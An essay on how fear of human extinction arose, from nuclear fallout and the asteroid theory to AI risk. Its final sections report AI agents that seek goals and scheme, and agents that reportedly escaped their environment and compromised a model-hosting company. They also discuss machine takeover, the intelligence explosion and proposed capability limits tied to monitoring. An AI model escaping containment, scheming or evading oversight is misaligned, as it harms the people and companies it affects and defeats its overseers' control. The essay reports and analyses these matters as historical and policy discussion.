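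The explosion threw some ten million tons of crushed coral, coated with radioactive material, into the air. It came down as white flakes over about 7,000 square miles of ocean. Some fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone, where one of the crew compared the flakes to sleet. By evening the men were vomiting, and the radio operator later died. Instruments detected traces of the fallout in Japan, India, Australia, the United States and parts of Europe.

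Before the test, anyone who lived a few miles from a likely target could expect to be safe. The American civil defence authorities admitted in 1955 that this was no longer true, because the wind could carry deadly fallout nearly 200 miles. This removed the main reason for thinking humanity would survive a nuclear war, since fallout could reach even villages that no enemy would bother to bomb.

About 8,000 bombs would be enough to cover the Earth's roughly 57 million square miles of land with fallout, if each covered 7,000 square miles and no dust fell in the sea or on ground that another bomb had already covered. Neither superpower had close to that many hydrogen bombs in 1954. The dust was also not deadly everywhere it fell, and instruments can detect traces of fallout far too small to hurt anyone. It was therefore possible but uncertain that a war would kill everyone. The test did show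 that the experts had badly misjudged both the size of the explosion and the area it would affect, so people had reason to doubt their reassurances.

Another worry was inherited damage. The geneticist Hermann Muller, who had discovered that radiation causes mutations, warned about radioactive contamination. People who survived a war might still pass its effects on to their children.

### From "quite likely" to "might possibly"

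Russell changed his forecast within months. In a book he published later in 1954, he warned of "the extermination of mankind" and no longer described farming villages. He wrote that humanity might otherwise last "another million million years" and achieve things nobody could yet imagine, and he asked whether all this hope was "to count for nothing".

Russell used humanity's long future as a reason to prevent a war, whereas Helmholtz, a century earlier, had used it only to reassure people. Russell's book is probably the first clear case of one author combining all six parts of the idea of existential risk. The extinction he describes is permanent, has a cause that scientists took seriously, would be humanity's own doing, could happen at any time, would destroy humanity's future, and can be prevented.

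Two days before Christmas, Russell read a short essay, "Man's Peril", on BBC radio. Torres puts the audience at six or seven million in one account and around eight million in another. Russell told them that if many hydrogen bombs were used "there will be universal death", quick for a lucky few and slow for everyone else. He admitted that nobody knew how far the radioactive particles might spread, but said the best authorities were unanimous that a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely" to end the human race.

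The broadcast led Russell to seek a joint statement from leading scientists. On a flight from Rome to Paris he heard the pilot announce that Einstein had died, but at his hotel he found a letter in which Einstein agreed to sign. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, published in 1955, repeated much of the broadcast. In the passage that Beard and Bronson quote, however, the authorities are unanimous only that such a war "might possibly" put an end to the human race. The scientists thus signed a much weaker claim than the broadcast's prediction that this was "quite likely", and one that barely goes beyond Lalande's remark that a comet could hit the Earth.

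The weaker version was enough to keep people discussing the subject. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In 1959 the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan wrote in The New Yorker that people now had the means to commit a crime that had no name, and proposed "omnicide—the murder of everyone". Odoevsky had described the crime in fiction 115 years earlier, but apparently too few people had needed a word for it. In 1961 President Kennedy, one of the two men who could have caused such destruction, told the UN General Assembly that everyone on Earth must "contemplate the day when this planet may no longer be habitable".

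### 1924, 1945 or 1954?

The idea that humanity could destroy itself by war arguably dates from the 1920s. Churchill, Schiller and Wells all expressed it, and Churchill's pamphlet reached a large audience. But to fear that extinction is near, people need some idea of how everyone would die. Haldane was the only one of these four writers who had such an idea, and he thought the prospect was very distant.

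In 1945 a few designers worried in secret that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, but the public had no comparable fear. Even in the following years, some of the earliest general studies of how humanity might die out or civilisation collapse were about soil erosion and pollution. Beard and Bronson cite two American books of 1948, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*.

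The fear is therefore best dated to 1954 as a public phenomenon, although well-known scientists first stated it in 1950. Torres's evidence for the change is a reading of archives in which references to human extinction go from almost none to "pretty much everywhere". Neither of Torres's two articles includes a count, and earlier references could still be found. But the change in Russell's forecasts supports the claim. In 1945 he opposed atomic war as strongly as he did in 1954, but he did not yet predict that it might leave nobody alive.

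Torres adds that the fear was exaggerated, because recent studies suggest that even an all-out nuclear war would not kill everyone. This doesn't affect the date, since people in 1954 could judge the danger only by the science they had.

Anders fits the same pattern. Although he insisted that 1945 was the turning point, he took eleven years to publish his main essay on the bomb. Pollmann (2018), in *Apokalypse für Anfänger*, counts him among the first to attempt a philosophical interpretation of it. Most Germans were busy rebuilding their country, she writes, and did not at first take in the scale of what had happened. A mass movement against nuclear weapons began there only when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer planned to give them to the West German army. In 1958, which he called "the Year 13 of the Calamity", Anders proposed a calendar that would start with Hiroshima.

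## Histories with several turning points

A calendar like the one Anders proposed has to start in a single year, but the histories by Moynihan, Torres and Harper don't. Moynihan describes ideas that build on one another over centuries, Torres describes sudden breaks in what people believe, and Harper describes fears that flare up and die down.

### Moynihan's four phases

Moynihan names the phases of his timeline after what people assumed about value in the universe. Before 1600 ("indestructible value"), people could not conceive of value being lost for good. Between 1600 and 1800 ("cosmic nonchalance"), they accepted that planets can perish but supposed that other inhabited planets replace them. From 1800 to 1950 ("cosmic loneliness"), they began to suspect that most of the universe is empty and hostile to life. He calls the phase since about 1950 "astronomical value", presumably after the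 enormous future that extinction would destroy.

In this scheme, "many accept human extinction as irreversible and plausible" only after 1800. Torres dates that acceptance to the 1850s, at most about fifty years later. Buffon predicted a permanent end in 1778, which falls in the phase that Moynihan describes as an "inability to recognize existential stakes". His prediction fits the scheme if the phases describe what most people assumed and Buffon was an exception, but then we can't use the phases to identify who had the idea first.

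The two historians disagree more about causes. Torres credits physics and the loss of faith, while Moynihan gives the heat death a single entry, under 1865, and puts more weight on astronomy. Around 1850, large reflecting telescopes showed that deep space is mostly empty. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of anyone else, and the first radio searches, in the 1960s, found nothing. If nobody else is out there, human extinction would be a greater loss, so Moynihan can count a discovery as a turning point even if it doesn't make extinction more likely.

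### Torres's four ruptures

Torres's history is about how vulnerable people believe humanity to be. In the Salon essay, Torres counts four ruptures, each of which replaced one existential mood with another.

- In the 1850s, educated people began to accept that extinction is inevitable, though millions of years away.
- In the mid-1950s, after the hydrogen bomb and Castle Bravo, people realised that humanity could soon destroy itself.
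- Between 1980 and the early 1990s, scientists accepted that nature could also destroy humanity at any time.
- In recent years, people have come to expect that the twenty-first century will be more dangerous than the twentieth.

Many new worries appeared between the second and third of these, including pesticides, overpopulation, engineered germs and "ultra-intelligent" machines. Torres doesn't count them as a rupture, presumably because people already knew by then that humanity could destroy itself.

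The most recent rupture is the least convincing. Each of the others follows a discovery or an event, but this one is an expectation without a clear date. Torres cites one survey in which four in ten Americans thought there was a 50 per cent chance that climate change would wipe out humanity, and another in which 55 per cent were at least somewhat worried that artificial general intelligence could threaten the species. Neither is compared with an earlier survey. The expectation is also at least a century old. Harper quotes Churchill's warning of 1924 that the First World War might prove only "a pale preliminary" of the horrors to come.

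*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) divides the academic study of existential risk, a field barely 25 years old, into three "waves", or approaches. Transhumanists shaped the first in the early 2000s. The second grew after 2009 with longtermism and effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good. The third draws on disaster studies and environmental science to examine how global systems fail. Unlike moods, which belong to a whole society and each displace the one before, the waves coexist, and one scholar can work in all three.

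### The asteroid that changed geologists' minds

Torres's account of the 1980s depends on what geologists believed before then. In the 1830s Lyell persuaded many of them to explain the Earth's past by slow processes that are still at work, such as erosion. William Whewell coined the word "uniformitarianism" in 1832 for part of Lyell's theory. Romano (2015) shows in *Reviewing the term uniformitarianism in modern Earth sciences* that the word later came to mean the whole theory. Torres says scientists concluded that natural disasters are always local, and believed this for almost 150 years.

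They had decent reasons to be suspicious of anything larger. According to Lateral's *A catastrophic hypothesis*, sudden worldwide catastrophes reminded them of religious explanations, and the assumption of slow change had served them well. It had influenced Darwin, and it fit the theory of continental drift.

In the late 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long a layer of clay near Gubbio, in Italy, had taken to form. The layer is about a centimetre thick and lies exactly where most of the plankton from the dinosaurs' time disappear from the rock. With his father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, he planned to estimate this from the amount of iridium in the clay. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but arrives steadily in meteorite dust, so a layer that took longer to form should contain more of it.

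In *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) reported results that made no sense as a measure of time. Of the 28 elements they measured, 27 varied in much the same way through the rock, but iridium rose about thirtyfold at the boundary. It rose 160-fold in Denmark and 20-fold in New Zealand. They first suspected a supernova, an exploding star. But iridium's two isotopes were present in the same proportions as in ordinary iridium, so the metal had very probably come from within the solar system.

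They proposed that an asteroid had hit the Earth, and they estimated its mass from the iridium:

M = sA / (0.22 f)

Here s is the iridium in each square centimetre of the clay layer (8 billionths of a gram), A is the surface area of the Earth, and f is the share of iridium in a typical meteorite (half a millionth). The factor 0.22 allows for debris that never spread round the world. It comes from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, which sent about 22 per cent of its material into the stratosphere. The formula gives an asteroid about 7 kilometres across. After comparing this with other methods, the team settled on 10 kilometres, give or take 4.

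Krakatoa also helped them work out how such an object could kill animals on the other side of the planet. They assumed that its dust had blocked about 3 per cent of sunlight. The asteroid would have thrown up about a thousand times as much, leaving a fraction of the light equal to

e^(−1000 × 0.03) = e^(−30) ≈ 10⁻¹³

This treats the dust as perfectly black. With more realistic dust, the sky might have been a tenth as bright as under a full moon, still far too dark for plants to grow. The team thought the darkness lasted several years. Plants and plankton stopped growing, the animals that ate them starved, and so did those animals' predators. Nuclear winter would work in a similar way.

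Most geologists and palaeontologists met the idea with "instant ridicule and derision", as the palaeontologist Michael Benton recalls in Discover's *The Day Everything Died*. The idea also faced two serious objections. The last dinosaur fossils in New Mexico seemed to be younger than the plankton extinction, and nobody had found the crater, which should have been about 200 kilometres wide. Alvarez and colleagues predicted that the dates would prove wrong. They also warned that the asteroid had probably fallen in the ocean, where the crater might be impossible to find.

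In *Chicxulub crater* (1991), Hildebrand, Penfield and colleagues identified the impact crater as a buried circular structure, 180 kilometres across, on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. Rocks from oil wells there showed the effects of a violent shock, and some matched the chemistry of glass that the impact had scattered far away. *New links between the Chicxulub impact structure and the Cretaceous/Tertiary boundary* (1992) added evidence from drilled cores.

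Two geophysicists, Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo, came across the crater in surveys for the Mexican oil industry and suspected that an impact had formed it, but other people kept looking for it for about a decade. In Salon, Torres credits the discovery to a graduate student, whose work came later.

Torres writes that the crater compelled the entire scientific community to agree "almost overnight". It settled whether there had been an impact, but many palaeontologists still doubted that the impact alone caused the extinctions. *Earth Science*, an encyclopedia article on gradualism and catastrophism, cites some later evidence suggesting that the impact completed a process begun by huge volcanic eruptions in India. This dispute hardly matters for the history of human extinction, since eruptions on that scale would also be a natural global catastrophe.

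In 1993 the NASA scientist David Morrison concluded that scientists could no longer rule out that a large comet might appear "at any time" and strike a blow that "might lead to human extinction".

An impact could happen "at any time", but the phrase makes the danger sound larger than it is. The discovery greatly changed what scientists thought possible, but it gave people little reason to worry more. Alvarez and colleagues estimated that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, or a 1 in a million chance per century. Even if such an impact were certain to kill everyone, the risk would be only a hundredth of Ord's estimate for all natural causes.

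### Losing an idea and getting it back

The claim in Salon that few people took natural global catastrophes seriously before the 1850s is unfair to scientists working around 1800, such as Cuvier and Laplace. Moynihan reports that in 1812 the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange tried to calculate how powerful an explosion would have to be to shatter a planet, because some astronomers thought the asteroids were the remains of a shattered planet.

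Geologists turned against such ideas in the 1830s, just as people were learning that Biela's comet crosses the Earth's orbit. Nobody had shown that comets were harmless, and Olbers's estimate of one collision every 220 million years was still available. The 1980 paper gives a similar figure, though for large asteroids rather than comets. *Theories of Terrestrial Mass Extinction by Extraterrestrial Objects* (2007) finds that European and North American scientists proposed such theories "intermittently" for at least 250 years.

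So the idea never disappeared, but for more than a century most experts refused to take it seriously. It started to come back well before 1980. Moynihan dates its return to 1950, when scientists began to ask whether supernovas had caused past mass extinctions. Alvarez and colleagues cite papers on this theory from 1954 to 1976, several of them in *Science* and *Nature*. These papers were about past extinctions, so Torres could still be right that hardly anyone applied the idea to humanity's near future. But the belief that disasters are always local was weaker by then than the Salon essay suggests.

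The idea that came back was also better than the one geologists had dropped. Cuvier had evidence of extinctions but no good account of their cause, and Olbers couldn't say what a collision would do, though he had a rate for them. The 1980 paper proposed a cause, reported a measured trace of it and described how it could kill. Geologists did not go back to explaining everything by catastrophes. Alvarez said in National Geographic's *A Catastrophic Career* that the crater ended uniformitarianism in its absolute form, and that geologists now see the planet's history as a mixture of slow change and sudden disaster.

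This is a problem for any history in which people only become more aware of danger. A well-read person in 1810 was closer to the truth about natural catastrophes than a professor of geology in 1910. Moynihan allows for this, writing that the new doctrine obstructed research for over a century. Torres also records that scientists embraced the belief that disasters are only local at about the time they discovered the second law. Educated Victorians thus learned of one way humanity would end while their geologists were telling them not to fear another.

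### Harper's panics

Harper uses "extinction panic" to mean a short, intense period of pessimism that follows rapid changes in science, technology or world politics and fades as people get used to them. His main example is the 1920s, when people had just lived through a pandemic and a world war and were worrying about machines. He also mentions early nineteenth-century England, several "spasms" of nuclear fear during the Cold War, and the alarm over famine and overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s. These panics did not come at regular intervals, although the headline of his essay describes the panic as returning after a hundred years "right on schedule".

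The 1920s are an imperfect model. Harper writes that the conviction that humanity might soon die out "gripped" the public, but the people he cites are well-known writers, and he himself suggests that such panics occur mainly among elites. He also defines a panic by the belief that humanity is beyond redemption. Churchill didn't believe that, since he wanted to strengthen the League of Nations, and Haldane thought atomic weapons were a very distant prospect.

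It isn't clear that the fear subsided either. Harper notes that governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons in 1925, less than a year after Churchill's essay, and that armies did not use chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War. But Huxley was still warning in 1936 that humanity would gradually destroy itself, and a year later the novelist Olaf Stapledon published *Star Maker*, which Moynihan describes as a comparative study of omnicide. If fear helped produce the treaty, the treaty is also evidence against Harper's view that such pessimism is unproductive.

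Harper takes comfort in humanity's survival even though nearly every generation has expected to be the last. This comfort is limited, because nobody would be alive to write about it if one of those generations had been right. He still calls the present problems "fundamentally new" and wants governments to treat existential risks as urgent.

### A slope, a staircase or a row of hills?

| Event | Moynihan: ideas accumulate | Torres: moods break | Harper: panics recur |
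|---|---|---|---|
| Second law of thermodynamics, 1850s | One entry among many in "cosmic loneliness", too remote to be pressing | First rupture, together with the loss of faith | Not among his panics |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Close to the start of the last phase; shakes faith in inevitable progress | Not a rupture, which comes with the hydrogen bomb and fallout | Leads to several spasms of fear, based on a real threat |
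| Asteroid theory and Chicxulub, 1980–1991 | Vindicates an older idea, but starts no new phase | Third rupture | Not among his panics |

None of the three events is a turning point for all three authors, partly because they are tracking different things. Moynihan describes a gradual growth in people's understanding of extinction and what it would destroy. Torres describes abrupt, lasting changes in what people believed could happen, and Harper describes fear that repeatedly rose and fell. Belief can change without causing widespread fear. For example, scientists have accepted since the nineteenth century that the Sun will fail, but this has never caused a panic.

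A history of lasting steps in understanding and a history of rising and falling fear can therefore both be right. When the Cold War ended, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its clock back to seventeen minutes to midnight, the furthest from midnight it has ever been. People worried less about nuclear war, but their beliefs about what the weapons could do stayed roughly the same. The overpopulation scare was different. The worldwide famines that experts had predicted didn't come, and many people stopped believing in the danger as well as fearing it.

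The histories conflict on how widespread the fear of extinction was before Castle Bravo. Torres writes that "almost no one" then worried about humanity destroying itself soon, whereas Harper thinks many people in the 1920s were already convinced that humanity might soon die out. The best evidence would be the same survey question repeated over decades. A jump from, say, 20 per cent in 1953 to 60 per cent in 1955 would show the sudden break that Torres describes, while a steady climb from 1945 would fit Moynihan's account better. Nobody ran such surveys in the 1920s, but Gallup asked Americans about another world war in 1950, four years before Castle Bravo, and 19 per cent thought it would mean "an end to mankind". Some of them may have meant the end of civilisation, as Churchill did when he wrote of extermination, but 19 per cent is still far more than "almost no one".

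Historians can also look at the reasons people gave. If knowledge accumulates, later writers should use earlier findings, as Kelvin used Helmholtz's theory of the Sun. After a rupture, they should give a reason nobody could have given before, as Russell did when he cited fallout. In a recurring panic, the technology changes but the complaint stays much the same. Schiller's prophets of 1924 feared we were "getting to know too much", and Schelling used almost the same words in 1961.

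The most useful evidence about the fears of the 2020s doesn't exist yet. If people calm down over the next twenty years while the danger stays the same, Harper will have been right to call these fears a panic. If people stay as worried as they are now, the 2020s will look more like one of Torres's ruptures. People might also calm down because someone has reduced the danger, which wouldn't support either Harper or Torres.

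## What each date implies about the novelty of AI risk

Much of the fear of the 2020s is about artificial intelligence (AI), and people who argue about it often appeal to history. Some say humanity has never faced anything like AI, while others reply that people have always feared their machines. Both can be right, because a danger can be new in three ways.

A risk can be new in three ways. The idea is new if nobody has described it before, the cause is new if the thing that could do the damage did not exist before, and the level of danger is new if the risk makes a disaster more likely. When Halley suggested that a comet could kill everything on Earth, the idea was new, but comets had been hitting the planet since it formed. The hydrogen bomb was a new cause and brought a new level of danger, though Odoevsky had already imagined humanity blowing itself up.

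### What follows from each date

If concern about extinction began in the Enlightenment, AI is a new hazard that fits into old concepts and a long effort to foresee such dangers. People in 1800 had no AI, but they could already ask whether everything of value might be lost for good, and Bayes had shown how to reason about events without precedent. When the concern began has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

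Dating existential risk thought to the heat death predictions of the 1850s implies little about whether AI risk is new, because nobody can prevent the heat death, and people argue about AI mainly because they think they can still affect what happens. Dating it to Darwin implies more, because if evolution taught people to fear extinction, then the fear of AI repeats the fear of a superior successor, with engineers instead of natural selection producing it.

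If existential risk thought began in 1945, AI is another means of self-destruction that humans have made. For Anders, it couldn't begin a new age, because humanity could already be wiped out. Ord places AI and the bomb in the same period, the Precipice, but he estimates that the existential risk from AI is a hundred times that from nuclear war. A historian who dated the Precipice from when the risk became very large might therefore start it with AI.

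Torres puts AI in the latest existential mood, and writes in Salon that few people worried much about it even 20 or 30 years ago. The essay gives no clear date for the change, but Ord supplies a plausible one in his February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the methods behind it, expressed deep concern about what they had created. By the end of that year, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. So at least the AI part of Torres's fourth rupture happened quickly and had an identifiable trigger.

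Harper compares the 2020s with the 1920s and writes that many of the worries of today's AI engineers "made their debut in the early 20th century". His examples include a robot takeover, machines that don't share human values, and people who lose their ingenuity by relying on machines. He also calls today's problems "fundamentally new", which is consistent if he means that the ideas are old and the causes are new. But he dates the ideas too late, because the fear of a machine takeover had already appeared in print in 1863.

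### Butler's machines still need us

Samuel Butler, an Englishman who lived in New Zealand for four years, got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he published an anonymous dialogue about it in a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, in late 1862. In June 1863 the same newspaper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

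Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life. He argues that they descend from the lever and have developed much faster than plants or animals ever did. People keep the machines that serve them best, and this shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. Small watches may replace big clocks, as later animals replaced the giant reptiles. People are also giving machines the power to regulate themselves, which will be to them "what intellect has been to the human race". He concludes that we are creating our own successors.

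Butler's machines don't kill anyone. He predicts that man will become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably be better off than he is now. The machines will treat us kindly because they need us to feed, repair and build them. Butler sees that this protection could end if machines learned to reproduce, and that people have an interest in teaching them. He thinks this is remote, and jokes about the courtship of steam engines.

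Then, with hardly any argument, he calls for "war to the death" and wants people to destroy every machine immediately. If they can't, he adds, that proves their servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant, but the jump makes sense if he thought that comfort doesn't make up for losing control. Even a well-treated humanity would then have lost something worth fighting for.

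Butler's letter is barely about human extinction, which he mentions only in passing, as a misfortune for the machines. It may still describe an existential catastrophe. On Ord's definition, humanity would have lost most of its potential if other beings kept it as livestock forever. Whether the letter's scenario meets Bostrom's definition is less certain, because that definition concerns intelligent life that began on Earth. Butler's machines also began on Earth, and he describes them as free of sin, envy and shame, so they might count as our heirs.

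### Čapek's robots and Nishimura's reply

In his 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the Czech writer Karel Čapek imagined a factory that sells artificial workers. His robots are made of flesh and bone, not metal. They rebel and kill everyone except one man, and their leader, Radius, announces that "Mankind is no more." Popular Science's *The first 'robots' were made of flesh and bone* points out that people were doomed even before the revolt, because they had left so much of life to machines that they had stopped having children.

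After the massacre, the robots discover that they can't reproduce, because one of the humans has burned the instructions. Butler counted on this kind of dependence on humans to keep people safe. Čapek's robots kill their makers anyway, so the dependence protects people only if the machines notice it in time and care about their own future. At the end, two robots fall in love, and the last man sees them as a new Adam and Eve. Humanity does not return, but it has a successor, as in d'Holbach.

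Harper reports that Čapek's play opened in Tokyo in 1923 and convinced a biology professor, Makoto Nishimura, that robots might destroy humanity. Nishimura decided to build benevolent ones. According to *Japan's First Robot*, he was writing editorials for an Osaka newspaper by 1928, when he showed his robot Gakutensoku in Kyoto. Gakutensoku, which means "learning from the laws of nature", could write words, and compressed air moved its head, hands and face. The Decoder contrasts it with Čapek's robots because Nishimura intended it as a friend to people, not a slave.

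Nishimura seems to have been an early believer in a strategy that AI developers still use, which is to build a good machine as a defence against bad ones, though his robot, which smiled and wrote, could not have stopped a robot revolt. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for the strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. The strategy depends on knowing how to make the machine good, which was easy for Nishimura because his robot couldn't do much.

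### Good's last invention

The mathematician I. J. Good was chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. His 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

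Given his definition, the machine could certainly design a better one. Whether an explosion follows depends on how hard each further improvement is. Suppose the first redesign takes a time t, and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total time for any number of redesigns stays below

t + tr + tr² + … = t / (1 − r)

If t is one year and r is one half, the machine could go through every later generation within two years. If r equals 1, progress is steady, and if r is greater than 1, it slows down. Good assumed that greater intelligence would speed up each step more than harder problems would slow it down. He might be wrong if progress depends on slow experiments or new factories. Szilard's chain reaction has a similar condition, since it grows only if each splitting atom splits more than one other. In 2026 Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared an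 intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

Good called the machine the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Bookmate includes this condition, but organism.earth, a website that collects quotations from Good, omits it, making him seem more carefree than he was. Still, he presented the machine primarily as a rescue, and his paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. According to the writer James Barrat, Good had changed his mind by 1998 and suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

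In the table, a dash again means that the author left the point open.

| Text | Conceivable | Permanent | Accepted cause | Human cause | Near | Preventable loss | Do humans lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | in passing | – | no | yes | no, "ages", though servitude has begun | yes, by destroying every machine | yes, and live on |
| Čapek, 1920 | yes | yes | no | yes | set in the future | partly | yes, then die |
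| Good, 1965 | yes | – | partly | yes | yes, before 2000 | yes, if the machine is docile | possibly |

All three writers agree that humans would bring the danger on themselves. Good comes closest to the full idea of existential risk. He had the advantage of writing eleven years after Castle Bravo, when educated readers already knew that a human invention might end the species. To that extent, the mid-twentieth-century dates explain his paper better than Darwin does.

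### Does anything about AI lack a precedent?

An AI system that pursues a goal might look for a way round a defence that stood between it and the goal, whereas a comet, a cooling Sun or a cloud of fallout would not. The idea is old in fiction, where Frankenstein's creature, Čapek's robots and even Wells's octopuses have aims of their own. But outside fiction, no earlier candidate for killing everyone had both aims of its own and the ability to plan against us.

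Until recently it was unclear whether AI systems would pursue goals at all. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the leading systems were game-playing programs that had learned to beat an opponent whatever it did. By 2024 they were language models, which learn by predicting text, and Ord found the change somewhat encouraging. He described them as "not (inherently) agents", and they had been trained on so much human writing that they had learned a great deal about human values. He thought the difficulty now was making them care about those values.

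Since then developers have trained language models to act. Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a summary of an interview with Ord, reports that he now describes models that seek goals and even scheme, and that he blames reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for getting results. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI escaped their intended environment in August 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even if the agents wished no one harm, this danger differs from a comet because an agent can treat a barrier as part of its task.

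Butler described loss of control without extinction in 1863, so this idea is not new either. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, revived his worry in the company's statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that shares human aims, might be a problem because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Butler's kindly machines illustrate this well. Here too, only the cause is new. Peoples and nations have often lost control of their future to others, although the whole species never has.

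Anders used the term "Promethean gap" for people's ability to make things, such as the atomic bomb, whose effects they can't imagine. The physicists who built the bomb understood how it worked. With AI the gap starts earlier, because developers don't fully understand the systems they make. Amodei writes that keeping control of these systems depends partly on how well people can look inside them.

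### Developers who warn about their own product

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. One Anthropic employee added that AI, like splitting the atom, could bring immense benefit and risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI admitted in September that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that improves itself without human help and remains aligned.

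Altman and Brockman want the companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The two men suggest measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

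(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score is better. Perplexity is a precise measure of how well a model predicts text, but it doesn't measure whether people can control the model. Altman and Brockman themselves want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. They don't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

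Like the atomic scientists, AI developers know more than the public about what they are making, and they have rivals. Szilard pressed for an American bomb because he feared a German one, and Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Altman and Amodei run the companies they warn about, whereas Szilard and Einstein couldn't stop the hydrogen bomb because the decision was Truman's. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, makes the point sarcastically, writing "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The founders of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* also had no financial stake in the bomb, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent when Amodei announced new restrictions on the company's work on 30 November, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, citing Reuters. The closest earlier case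 is Victor Frankenstein, a private inventor who foresaw that his work might end the species and tore up the second creature.

A company's warning about its product can also advertise the product's power, so it is better evidence of sincerity when the company gives something up. Anthropic has delayed work on its next model by at least six weeks. It has also promised not to use any new leading model for research on better models until 14 days after training it, although Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scornfully compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level of ability; over six generations, the 14-day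 waits would total 84 days.

Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if he came to think that nobody could build AI safely. A company that stops alone loses its place while its rivals continue, so he and Altman want common rules. This explains how people who sincerely fear a technology can keep building it, but people who didn't fear it would say the same thing. Amodei and Altman's motives matter when deciding how far to trust them with AI, but much less when judging its danger, just as Churchill's wish to promote the League of Nations didn't make poison gas less dangerous.

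### Is the level of danger new?

In 2020, Ord judged the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI to be 1 in 10. He started from experts' view that AI agents had a roughly even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. His figure therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such agents arrive. If their arrival is now close to certain and nothing else has changed, the overall chance would be about 1 in 5.

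Ord did not raise the figure in his 2024 talk. He said that none of his main estimates had "moved that far" and that the picture for AI was "mixed", because the race between companies had made things worse while new interest from governments had made them better. He also suggested that language models might level off near human ability because they learn from human writing.

Two of Ord's reasons for comfort have weakened since 2020. Models now act as agents, and their abilities have not levelled off. By late 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Ord's warning about the race looks even more justified than it did. These changes don't give us a new estimate, but anyone who accepted 1 in 10 in 2020 for his reasons now has grounds to go higher.

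So the idea of AI risk is old, but AI is a new cause of existential risk. If Ord is even roughly right, AI has also raised the level of danger more than nuclear weapons did. The cause is new even if his estimate is wrong, and his estimate doesn't depend on the idea being new.

### Two bad inferences

Failed predictions do not prove that a fear is false. Harper comes close to suggesting they do when he writes that machines did not replace human life and labour, as some people predicted they would in the 1920s, the 1960s and the 1980s. He stops short of that by adding that we should worry but not panic. An anonymous online record of failed AI forecasts marks I. J. Good's prediction as closed because the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. That refutes Good's date, but not his argument about what would happen once someone built the machine.

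Three false alarms are also very little evidence. By the formula that gives 1/(n + 2) after n safe centuries, three failures leave a 1 in 5 chance that the next alarm is real. The calculation is crude because it assumes that every alarm is equally likely to be real, although the evidence behind them differed. Butler could point to steam engines and Čapek to factories, whereas the people who signed the statement of July 2026 could point to machines that already do a share of their own research. Reassurances have failed too. Rutherford and Haldane both explained why nobody would soon release the energy in the atom, and both were proved wrong within about twenty years.

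An unprecedented danger can have familiar parts, so history can still help people respond to it. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that a clear and present threat would unite humanity. When Covid came, the unity lasted a few months before old divisions returned, and governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He concluded that people must use those few months well, a lesson that isn't specific to viruses.

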